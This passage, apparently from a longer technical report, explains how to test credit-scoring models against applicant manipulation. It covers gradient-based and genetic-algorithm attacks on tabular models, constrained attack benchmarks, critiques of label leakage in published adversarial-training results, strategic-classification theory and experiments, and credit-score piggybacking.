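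| 0.15 to 0.85 | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.06 to 0.94 | 20.0% | 19.0% |

The AUC of both models fell as the default rate rose, with the largest drop at the first increase. AUC fell more for logistic regression than for the trees, and it fell more for both models on the out-of-time set than on the held-out set.

The features and the trained models stayed the same in this test, so the predictions didn't change. The volatility and the flip rate would be zero, and the whole loss of AUC comes from the new labels. Those labels depend on which borrowers are similar, and boosted trees also group similar borrowers. The trees may have lost less partly because they agree more closely with the nearest-neighbour method that produced the labels. In a real recession, defaults might rise most among people in a particular industry, regardless of what similar borrowers did in the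 old data. Bueff and colleagues distinguish their scenario from a proper stress test, which would have to model the economic cycle.

They also measured robustness by searching for changes to a single feature that would reverse a prediction, rather than adding a fixed amount of noise. They then averaged the distance between the changed cases and the original. A larger distance means a more robust prediction. The trees scored higher than logistic regression on 49 of the 50 features, but the scale of the scores is unclear, as it is for ArPPV.

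Dividing a feature's range into bands can reveal local weaknesses that an average hides. With two bands, the trees scored 11.1 and 13.5 on the feature labelled variable01. With three, they scored 11.3 and 15.8 on the lower two but only 5.3 for values above 15. A band's score is meaningful only if the band contains borrowers. Several features in the data have minimum values of about −1,000,000, which look like codes for missing entries. For seven of these features, the middle band ran from roughly −667,000 to −333,000 and scored exactly zero, probably because no borrower fell into it rather than because the model is fragile there.

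## Searching for harmful changes an applicant could make

Random noise simulates accidental errors, but an applicant who wants a loan makes only the changes that help her. To find out how far she could lower her predicted risk, a tester has to search for the change that lowers it most, instead of averaging over many random ones.

### Why random noise misses rare changes

Suppose a model has learned to cut the predicted risk by six percentage points when stated income is between $59,900 and $60,100, because a few borrowers in that range happened to repay. A refused applicant earns $55,000. Raw noise of $3,080 moves her into the range in only 0.7 per cent of copies, so a test with 50 copies of her application misses the fault about seven times in ten. Even when one copy lands there, it adds little to the average change. But $60,000 is a round figure she might well enter if she exaggerates her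 income.

Noise also rarely produces the best combination of changes. If 20 features each move the predicted risk by 0.2 percentage points in a random direction, as in the earlier linear model, all 20 lower it together in about one noisy copy in a million. An applicant who knows which direction helps for each feature can lower the predicted risk by the full four points on the first attempt.

### The search as an optimisation problem

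Let $f(x)$ be the predicted risk for an application $x$. The tester looks for the changed application $x'$ with the lowest risk that meets three constraints:

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} x'_j = x_j & \text{if the applicant does not control feature } j,\\ |x'_j - x_j| \le b_j & \text{if she does},\\ g_k(x') = 0 & \text{for every relation } k. \end{cases}$$

The first constraint freezes features such as the repayment history that a credit bureau supplies. The second gives each remaining amount its own budget $b_j$. For a categorical feature such as loan purpose, the tester lists the permitted alternatives instead. Budgets can differ between applicants. For example, if staff have checked an applicant's payslips, her income budget should be close to zero.

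The third constraint is that the application must stay consistent. If the applicant claims a higher income, for example, her debt-to-income ratio must fall. As with random noise, the easiest way to enforce this is to change only the fields she fills in and recalculate the rest. Fraud detection has the same problem. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, consider fraudsters who manipulate raw data that go through complex feature engineering before reaching the model.

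The constraints also allow genuine improvements, such as paying off card debt before applying. A tester looking for weaknesses has to limit the search to changes that leave the correct label the same, such as reporting a false income, or check the results by hand.

### Following the slope

For a model with a smooth response, a program can calculate the gradient, which is the slope of the predicted risk in the direction of each feature. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each slope and moves every feature by its full budget in the direction that lowers the risk:

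$$x'_j = x_j - b_j \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Suppose a lender's model predicts risk as 0.30 − 0.4 × income + 0.3 × card use, with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.35. An applicant with an income of 0.2 and card use of 0.6 has a risk of 0.40, so she is refused. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, FGSM raises her income to 0.3 and lowers her card use to 0.5. Her risk falls to 0.33 and the lender approves her. If each feature had moved by 0.1 in a random direction, she would have had a one-in-four chance of approval.

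One large step works less well when the response curves. If risk falls until income reaches 0.25 and then rises again, a step from 0.2 to 0.3 goes past the lowest point. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the slope after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left[x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\big(\nabla f(x^{(t)})\big)\right].$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In a linear model the slopes are constant, so PGD and FGSM end at the same point.

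DeepFool looks for the shortest route across the cut-off instead of the lowest risk within a fixed budget. It treats the model as if it were linear around the applicant and calculates the smallest step that would reach the cut-off $c$:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)-c}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The applicant above needs to lower her risk by 0.05. DeepFool raises her income by 0.08 and lowers her card use by 0.06, which brings her risk to exactly the 0.35 threshold. It then adds a small overshoot to cross the threshold. For a curved model, DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point. The length of the step measures how close she was to a different decision.

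### Searching without gradients

Gradients are useless for random forests and boosted trees, whose predictions change in steps and are flat in between. They are also unavailable if a vendor keeps the model secret. In either case, the tester can try changes and keep those that work. This is easy for a single categorical feature. If the form offers 14 loan purposes, running the model 14 times shows which one gives the lowest risk.

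When a model has many features, there are too many combinations of changes to try them all, so testers use methods such as genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of altered applications, keeps the most successful, combines their values, adds small random changes and repeats. It needs only the model's outputs and can handle categories and rules as well as amounts. It is slower than methods that follow the slope of the model's output, and it may miss a harmful change that exists, so surviving a weak search is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

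The same difficulty affects adversarial training, in which developers add attacked cases with their correct labels to the training data to teach the model to resist them. The usual methods require a model with gradients. In *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei therefore adapted the idea to boosted trees, which lenders often use.

### Attacks that respect the rules of credit data

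Early research on such searches focused on images, where an attacker can change any pixel independently. In 2020 Salah Ghamizi and colleagues studied credit scoring, where an applicant controls only some features and the lender uses them to calculate others by rules the applicant cannot see. Relations between features can also make the gradient methods fail, since a step that lowers the risk may produce an application that breaks a rule. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, a collaboration with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, continued this work with three algorithms that produce altered cases satisfying such rules.

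In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested more than 200 neural networks with the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which combines two searches. CAPGD is a version of PGD that penalises broken rules and adjusts values to satisfy the rules again. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm with three objectives: to make the model wrong, to keep the changes small and to break as few rules as possible.

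Their benchmark, TabularBench, covers five tasks. The credit task has 1,220,092 loans from Lending Club, with 28 features and nine non-linear relations between them. Five types of network gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
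| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

About 80 per cent of the loans belong to one class, so a network that gave every loan the same label would be right for either 20 or 80 per cent of them. An accuracy of zero on clean data is therefore possible only if the figures cover a single class, probably the loans that a lender should refuse. If so, four of the five networks accepted nearly all of these loans after the attack.

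The clean scores did not indicate how vulnerable the models were to attack. After ordinary training, the clean scores differ by about three percentage points, while the attacked scores range from 0.0 to 53.6. STG, the exception, has gates that select features during training, and it may have dropped some of the features that the attack exploits.

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust, but it did little for VIME and ruined STG and TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues write that it improves robustness in every case, but the figures for those last two models contradict this. A lender should measure performance on unaltered applications again after such training, because a network that approves everyone is not meaningfully robust.

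Measured robustness also depends on whether the search respects the relations between features. After ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no link between how well a network withstood unconstrained attacks and how well it withstood attacks that respect these relations. They conclude that ignoring the relations overstates robustness. An unconstrained search produces impossible applications, which the lender's checks would reject, and can miss a consistent one that would succeed. If a tester counts the impossible applications as successes, however, the test understates robustness.

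### An experiment on peer-to-peer loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran a broader comparison of attacks on another Lending Club file, which contains 396,030 loans and is the source of the income figures in the section on noise. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) describes a file of the same size, with loans from June 2007 to December 2016.

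They trained logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They treated six features as under the applicant's control: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation (the share of available credit in use), loan purpose and zip code. FGSM and PGD could move each amount by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with PGD taking 40 steps of 0.01. DeepFool had no fixed limit on the size of its changes. The fourth attack was min-max corruption, the salt-and-pepper noise described earlier, applied to a tenth of the values.

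The AUC of models trained only on clean data fell under all four attacks:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |

Freezing the other features greatly reduced the attack's effect. In a preliminary test where every feature could change, PGD with the same budget lowered the AUC to 0.74. A budget of 0.4 lowered it to 0.07, so the model ranked nearly all defaulters as safer than repayers.

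The attacks changed the decisions more than the ranking, so the losses in the table look modest. Each test fold had about 12,300 defaulters. On clean data, logistic regression missed 24 per cent of them. Under FGSM it missed 35 per cent, or roughly 1,300 more bad loans. Under DeepFool it missed 44 per cent, although the AUC was slightly higher than under FGSM. DeepFool stops just past the cut-off, where a defaulter still has a higher risk score than most repayers.

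Min-max corruption looks about as harmful as a deliberate search, but the comparison is uneven because corruption can change an income by its whole range, while FGSM can change it by only a tenth of that range.

### Only the defaulters' applications changed

Logistic regression approved 83.9 per cent of the borrowers who later repaid, and exactly the same share under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. These three searches also left the figure unchanged for the other two models, while min-max corruption lowered it for all three models. The searches must have changed only the defaulters' rows, because if they had also altered repayers' applications, some of the refused ones would have crossed the cut-off and raised the figure. This fits the method section, where Niewzwaag and colleagues describe pushing defaulted loans towards the repaid class.

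Real applicants do not know for certain whether they will default, and those who would repay have just as much reason to exaggerate after a refusal. The choice of whom to attack largely determines the result. Logistic regression adds up weighted features before converting the total into a probability, so the same FGSM step lowers every total by the same amount. If all applicants had taken that step, their ranking and the AUC of 0.904 would have stayed the same, apart from small effects where a value reached the end of its range. The lender would still have approved more loans, both bad and good.

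### The size and consistency of the changes

A budget of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the range that the scale covers. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before they rescaled the features, but they do not give the cut-offs. The highest income in the raw file is $8,706,582 and the lowest is zero. The budget in dollars depends on what the cleaning removed:

| Highest income after cleaning | Budget of 0.1 | As a share of the median income |
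|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $25,000 | 39% |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 156% |
| $8,706,582 (nothing removed) | $870,658 | 1,360% |

Even $25,000 is a large lie for a borrower earning $45,000, though many borrowers in the mortgage sample described earlier exaggerated on a similar scale. The other two amounts would stand out to anyone who read the application.

The attacks could also change the four amounts independently, even though some of them are linked. A borrower who earns $90,000 with a debt-to-income ratio of 4 per cent pays $300 a month on her debts. If she claims to earn $115,000, the ratio falls to 3.1 per cent. If the ratio's scale runs from 0 to 50, an independent downward step of 0.1, or 5 percentage points, takes it to −1 per cent unless the program stops at zero. Card balance and utilisation are also linked, since halving the balance under the same credit limit halves utilisation.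 Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully capture what is feasible and recommend constraint-aware searches for future work.

They call the amounts self-reported, but this is certain only for income. *LendingClub notebook*, which analyses what appears to be the same file, defines income as self-reported but doesn't say the same of card balance or utilisation, which lenders commonly take from a credit bureau. The file also records whether Lending Club verified each borrower's income, so a stricter test could have kept the verified incomes fixed.

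The searches were too weak in one respect, because they calculated steps only for the four amounts and left the categories unchanged. Nobody searched for the best loan purpose, although that is the easiest entry to change. Only the min-max corruption changed the loan purpose, and it did so at random.

### A suspiciously high starting point

The clean AUC of about 0.90 may be so high because some column in the smaller file reveals whether the borrower repaid. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) found default difficult to predict from 14 features of 2.26 million Lending Club loans. Accuracy rose to the high 90s when the data included the total that each borrower had paid, which largely reveals the outcome.

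The zip code is a plausible candidate. *LendingClub notebook* defines the zip code field as containing only the first three digits, yet the addresses in the file end in five-digit codes. These addresses also look invented, since the code 05113 appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia among the first five loans. The 78 columns in the notebook's final table allow for only ten different zip codes among all the loans. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), which uses about 396,000 Lending Club loans, flags the address as a source of geographic bias.

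Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the zip code as a feature. They also repeated the whole experiment on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer platform, using the applicant's state instead of the zip code. The clean AUC there was only 0.70 to 0.71. Min-max corruption, the only attack that altered zip codes, cut the AUC by more than 0.04 on Lending Club but by less than 0.01 on Prosper. Both differences would be expected if the invented zip codes revealed the outcome. Other differences between the platforms could also explain them, but comparing default rates across the ten codes would quickly settle the question.

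If the zip code leaks the outcome, the Lending Club results understate how much false amounts can damage an ordinary credit model, because the searches could not change the most informative feature. On Prosper, FGSM lowered the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.588, a much larger drop than on Lending Club.

### When an attack reveals the answer

Niewzwaag and colleagues also trained each model on a mixture of 80 per cent clean and 20 per cent attacked cases, once for each attack and once with all of them combined. The transformer's AUC on Lending Club was:

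| Attack used in training | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Min-max test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Min-max | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

After training on FGSM attacks, the transformer separated defaulters from other borrowers much better on manipulated applications than on clean ones, with an AUC of 0.980 against 0.901. It caught 94 per cent of defaulters who had manipulated their applications but only 68 per cent of those who had not. Defaulters would therefore have done better to leave their applications unchanged. An attacker always has that option, so a proper worst-case search should never make a model look better than it does on clean data.

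The cause is label leakage, where the perturbation reveals the correct answer. For example, 100 defaulters and 100 repayers might have scaled incomes spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3 in both groups. Income then doesn't predict default, and the best possible AUC is 0.5. If the tester adds 0.1 to the defaulters' incomes only, all the defaulters are above 0.3 and all the repayers below it. A model trained on these data reaches an AUC of 1 by detecting the tester's change.

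The lending experiment has the same flaw in a milder form. FGSM moved the defaulters' amounts by a fixed step and left the repayers' amounts alone. A model trained on such cases can learn that an unusual combination of income, debts and card use marks a defaulter. Niewzwaag and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that the models learn to detect the shift and that this makes the altered defaulters easier to separate. They still claim large gains in robustness, which the scores cannot support.

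The results for logistic regression show a second problem. After FGSM training, its AUC was 0.898 on clean data and 0.947 on attacked data. An attack calculated from that same model could only have lowered the AUC, because a linear model responds to each feature in the same direction everywhere, so every step would have reduced the defaulters' predicted risk. The attack must therefore have been calculated from a different model, most likely the one trained on clean data. The experiment measured resistance to old manipulations, whereas real applicants would adapt to the model in use.

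Leakage also affects the smaller gains from DeepFool training, which Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute to a more resistant decision boundary. The evidence is that logistic regression trained on DeepFool did better under FGSM (0.918) than on clean data (0.901).

In a sound version of the experiment, the tester would attack applications regardless of whether the applicants later repaid, in both the training and the test data. The tester would run a new search against each finished model and keep the original application whenever the search failed to improve on it. An attacked score above the clean one would then indicate a bug.

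### Training against one attack and facing another

The min-max tests are the most reliable part of the comparison, because this corruption changed repayers' and defaulters' applications alike. Training on FGSM or PGD gave no protection against it, and there is no reason to expect that learning to detect one particular shift would help a model handle a different kind of corruption. Those models had AUCs of 0.852 to 0.861 on the min-max test, against 0.855 to 0.864 for models trained on clean data, and each did slightly worse than its clean-trained counterpart.

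Min-max training did not help much against the gradient attacks either. Under FGSM, it raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.862 to 0.864 but lowered that of the neural network from 0.873 to 0.863. Training on FGSM protected almost perfectly against PGD, and vice versa, but the two attacks barely differ here, since they make identical changes for logistic regression and nearly identical ones for the other models.

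Training on FGSM also made the neural network refuse fewer applicants. On clean data, its accuracy rose from 0.815 to 0.848 because most borrowers repay, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 77 to 68 per cent. The AUC barely changed, so a stricter cut-off could reverse much of that drop, but a lender that looked only at accuracy would not notice that it was approving more bad loans.

Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training when a lender doesn't know which manipulation to expect. The high scores it produces under FGSM and PGD have the same leakage problem. On the min-max test, it raised the AUC by about 0.01 for the neural network and the transformer and lowered it slightly for logistic regression. The gains disappeared on Prosper, where the neural network scored 0.691 on the same test after mixed training and 0.690 after clean training, and the other two models did worse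 than after clean training.

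## How people change their behaviour when a score rewards it

The searches in the previous section allow any change within the budget without penalty and rule out any change beyond it. They also assume that the applicant knows how the model works. In practice, a change takes money or time or carries risk, and most applicants have to guess which changes will help. A simulated decision flip therefore does not show how many people would make the change that caused it.

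### Weighing the gain against the cost

Computer scientists study this question under the name strategic classification, also the title of a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In the usual model, the lender publishes a rule, and each applicant then chooses the feature values that suit her best. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines her utility as the benefit of the decision minus the cost of changing her features. For a yes-or-no decision, *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) models a refused applicant as changing her features if the change gets her approved and costs no more than approval is worth to her.

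Suppose a lender's score rewards phone calls, and approval is worth $50 to a refused applicant. Thirty extra calls would cost her $18 in money and trouble, and 60 would cost $72. She will make the extra calls if she needs 30 to reach the cut-off, but she will make none if she needs 60. A hard cut-off therefore mostly changes the behaviour of people just below it.

A model of this behaviour needs a measure of how much money or effort each change takes, and researchers usually assume one. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) notes that the common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two cases are, given the spread and correlations of the features. This distance is convenient for calculations, but it doesn't measure money or effort. Two features can be equally spread out in the data even though one takes a minute to change and the other takes a year.

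### How far one feature moves

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, study a linear rule, under which every extra unit of a feature earns the same reward. They assume that the cost of a change grows with its square. For one feature with a natural value of $x$, a person who changes it to $x'$ has the utility

$$u(x') = \alpha + \beta x' - \frac{c}{2}(x'-x)^2.$$

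Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ is the weight on the feature and $c$ determines the cost. The best choice is where the slope of the utility is zero:

$$\beta - c(x'-x) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x' = x + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

In the phone call example, $c$ is $0.04, so each extra call costs about 4 cents more than the one before. If the lender paid $1 per call instead of using a cut-off, the applicant would make 25 extra calls, because the 25th would cost her 98 cents and the 26th would cost $1.02.

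The change raises her score by $\beta \times \beta/c$, or $\beta^2/c$, so doubling the weight on a feature quadruples the effect of manipulation on the score. If $c$ were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount and the lender could correct them by lowering $\alpha$. Predictions get worse when some people can change a feature more easily than others, because the lender can't tell a naturally high value from a manipulated one.

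### A strong predictor that is cheap to change

Suppose a lender wants to score its customers' ability to repay, which has a standard deviation of 10 points across customers. It can use either the number of texts a customer sends, which has a correlation of 0.8 with ability to repay, or the number of calls the customer receives, which has a correlation of 0.6. If each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the best weight is 8 for texts alone or 6 for calls alone.

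Customers then learn the rule. For texts, $c$ is 16 for half of them and 3.2 for the other half, who are no better or worse at repaying. Calls received are ten times as costly to change for everyone. The lender subtracts the average gain from all scores, which leaves these results:

| | Texts sent | Calls received |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error before manipulation | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Score gain for people who find it hard | 4.0 | 0.2 |
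| Score gain for people who find it easy | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| Typical error after manipulation | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Texts were the better predictor before the customers responded. Afterwards they are useless at a weight of 8, because the typical error is 10 points, the same as if the lender gave everyone the average score. The lender can still use texts if it lowers the weight to 4. The gains then shrink to 1 and 5 points and the typical error is 7.5, which is lower than with calls.

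Björkegren and colleagues build this adjustment into training. Their "strategy-robust" method chooses the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. In a simulation with three features, an ordinary regression put a weight of 3.01 on the most predictive feature, which was also the easiest to change. Its average squared error was 0.25 on the training data but about 4,200 once the simulated people responded. The strategy-robust method cut that weight to 0.29 and raised the next feature's weight from 0.10 to 0.50, which reduced the error after people responded to 6.86. Predicting the average for everyone would have given an error of about 10, which means much of the original information was still lost.

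Regular retraining did not solve the problem in this simulation, because each new rule looked accurate only until people responded to it. The second rule, trained on the manipulated data, had an error of 1.9 on those data and about 1,490 in use. After 1,000 rounds, the rules were still switching between high and low weights on the first feature. Björkegren and colleagues chose costs of manipulation that would make it very damaging, and they note that retraining settles down in some cases.

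### An experiment with 1,557 phone users in Kenya

To measure how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, instead of assuming it, Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones. It resembled the digital-credit apps that many Kenyans use to borrow small sums, which turn phone records into a credit score. Some borrowers have learned to exploit those credit apps. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and had taken $30,000 in one day.

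Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so participants received cash instead of loans. Each week the app offered a new "challenge", and participants who accepted it and uploaded their data received the money by phone. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on their behaviour.

In other weeks, the app paid for a single randomly assigned behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The amounts were also random, and some were negative, so that participants lost money for each action. Because chance determined who faced which reward, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the rewards and use them to estimate $c$:

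| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |

The last column applies the formula $\beta/c$. Texts cost much less to change than calls, and outgoing calls cost less than half as much to change as incoming ones. Outgoing texts cost only slightly less to change than incoming ones, perhaps because people can ask their friends to text them. The estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, the estimated effect of a one-cent reward was 24.5 extra texts sent, with a standard error of 16.1.

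People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Participants who called themselves tech-savvy found it 9 per cent easier on average. When differences that the survey did not explain are included, someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, which fits the assumption of quadratic costs reasonably well, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

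### Paying people to look like high earners

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. The payment followed either a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, chosen at random, and whether the participant could see the rule was also random. The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and drops weak features. All the rules used at most three features, so that people could read them on a small screen. Participants who saw the rule also received a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

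For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule put slightly less weight on calls and deducted only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were harder to change.

The researchers measured the typical gap between what each rule paid a participant and what she should have received given her actual characteristics. Averaged over all the targets, the errors were:

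| Rule | Secret | Disclosed | Rise over the secret standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 9.3% |

Björkegren and colleagues put these losses at 23 per cent and about 8 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The 9.3 per cent figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the revision is small compared with the uncertainty. That figure compares the robust rule when disclosed with the standard rule when secret. Compared with its own secret version, the disclosed robust rule lost about 11 per cent.

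When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the other's, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For the income target alone, its error was 5 per cent lower, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.495).

When participants knew only the target, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When they saw the rule, 75 per cent went in the direction it rewarded, although few of the individual estimates were statistically significant. Keeping the rule secret therefore gave protection during these weekly challenges, but a lender can't assume that it will last, since the fraudster with 30 SIM cards studied his target for several months.

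The model of rational response greatly overestimated the standard rules' error after disclosure. It predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. If a model that includes costs can overstate the harm this much, a worst-case search that ignores them may do so too. *Beyond Rational Illusion* proposes replacing the perfectly rational person in these models of people's responses with a more realistic one.

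### How far the Kenyan results apply to lending

The experiment measured how people change their phone use for money, not whether they repay loans. A borrower has to repay the money, so she may gain less from the same amount than a participant who keeps it. The experiment also openly invited participants to game the rule, and they did not risk an accusation of fraud. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in participants' income to begin with, and a lender with a stronger model has more accuracy to lose.

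The measured costs may be more useful to a lender than the overall loss. A lender could fill in the "cost to fake" column of the fragility table by running a similar experiment or by asking people. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But in the online appendix of August 2026, rules based on the survey cut the predicted error for a disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 with measured costs. They made almost no difference for intelligence.

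### Faking a signal or becoming a better risk

The Kenyan payments rewarded behaviour that had no effect on the participant's income. In lending, the same change in a feature can be real or gamed. Suppose a borrower owes $3,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, or 60 per cent of her limit. If she pays off $2,000 from her salary, she uses 20 per cent and owes less. She could instead game the score by borrowing the $2,000 from her brother until the card company has reported her balance. Her credit report would also show 20 per cent, but her total debt would be the same.

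*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of college applicants who pay for help that raises their exam score without preparing them any better for college. Studying the subject would improve both their score and their preparation. Later outcomes can help a tester distinguish manipulation from real improvement. For example, if borrowers whose card use fell before they applied default as rarely as those whose card use was always low, the fall was probably a real improvement for most of them.

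Gaming a score is not always dishonest. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes people who reword an inoffensive post after a filter has removed it, which corrects the filter's mistake. Likewise, a reliable borrower may have to make pointless phone calls to get a loan she already deserved.

A lender may defend itself against manipulation by raising its cut-off. If it expects applicants to gain 12 points by gaming the score and raises the cut-off by 12, a reliable applicant who changed nothing may now be refused. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* uses the term "social burden" for the average effort or expense it takes qualified people to get the right decision. This burden can be heavier for one group than another, because the same change may be harder for some groups to make. In the exam example, families with less money would find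 the extra help harder to afford.

### When gaming carries information

Manipulation can improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the better risks. The economist Michael Spence described a similar effect in the job market in 1973. Suppose reliable and unreliable borrowers both save $20 a month, so savings do not predict repayment. A lender then starts to reward savings. Reliable borrowers find it ten times easier to save more because they have money left at the end of the month. By the formula, their savings rise ten times as much, for example by $40 when unreliable borrowers' savings rise by $4. The two groups now save $60 and $24 a month, so the lender can tell them apart.

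The strategy-robust method tends to put more weight on the feature if the training data contain this pattern, and less if riskier borrowers find the feature easier to change. A lender would need evidence about who responds before relying on such an effect. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting larger digital loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile-money accounts. Those savings could help them repay, but not if they withdraw the money as soon as the loan arrives.

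### Renting someone else's credit history

US credit scores are a well-documented example of a feature that people pay to change. A credit card holder can add an "authorised user", usually a spouse or child, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears on the authorised user's credit report, including the years before she joined. Around 2007, companies began selling this status to strangers, who never received a card. People call the practice piggybacking.

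Sellers charged between $325 and $4,000 per account, according to the law firm Orrick (2020). The FTC alleged that one company, BoostMyScore, promised increases of 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how such an account could affect a credit score. They used 232,467 US credit records from 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, so they can't be compared with the points BoostMyScore promised. The researchers gave every record a simulated account opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

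The average score rose by 6.9 points. It rose by 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, for people whose oldest account was less than two years old, and from 44.6 to 64.0 for those with at most two accounts of their own. More than a quarter of the subprime borrowers, who have the lowest scores, moved up to near-prime without becoming any more likely to repay.

The customers whom sellers target may gain much less. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments, only 7.9 per cent reached near-prime, so even the lowest price of $325 works out at about $4,100 for each borrower who moves up. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts, half reached near-prime or better, at a cost of about $650 each. The small gains for borrowers with missed payments may explain why FICO, which helped the FTC in a case against a seller, found in its own simulations that purchased accounts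 rarely lifted low scores into the 700s quickly. FICO has an interest in showing that its score is hard to manipulate, but Avery and colleagues found a similar limit for people with missed payments.

Ranking features by average importance would probably have missed this weakness. Over a third of the people in the sample already had at least one authorised-user account, and these accounts raised their scores by only 0.49 points on average. When Avery and colleagues refitted the model without this information, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, fell slightly, from 57.1 to 57.0. The drop was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also have the most to gain from buying an authorised-user account.

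By 2010, FICO had responded to the problem by reducing the weight on authorised-user accounts, while VantageScore, a rival score, excluded them. In a later settlement, the FTC barred the defendants from selling services that add people to accounts without giving them actual access.

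## Removing and inserting cues in text classification

A tester can't change a word by a small amount, the way they could add $500 to an income. To find out which words a text classifier relies on, the tester has to delete, change or insert whole words, and check after each edit that the text's correct label is still the same.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A program could add noise to those numbers, but the result usually wouldn't correspond to any text that someone could write. Distance between vectors is also a poor guide to meaning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) listed the words nearest to "book" in RoBERTa, a language model that developers adapt for tasks such as sorting reviews. The list included "library", but also "cook", "meat"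 and "coal".

Word vectors also shift when developers train the model for a task. Chew and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that all those containing "movie" were unfavourable. Before training, the words nearest to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", so a neutral word now worked much like a criticism.

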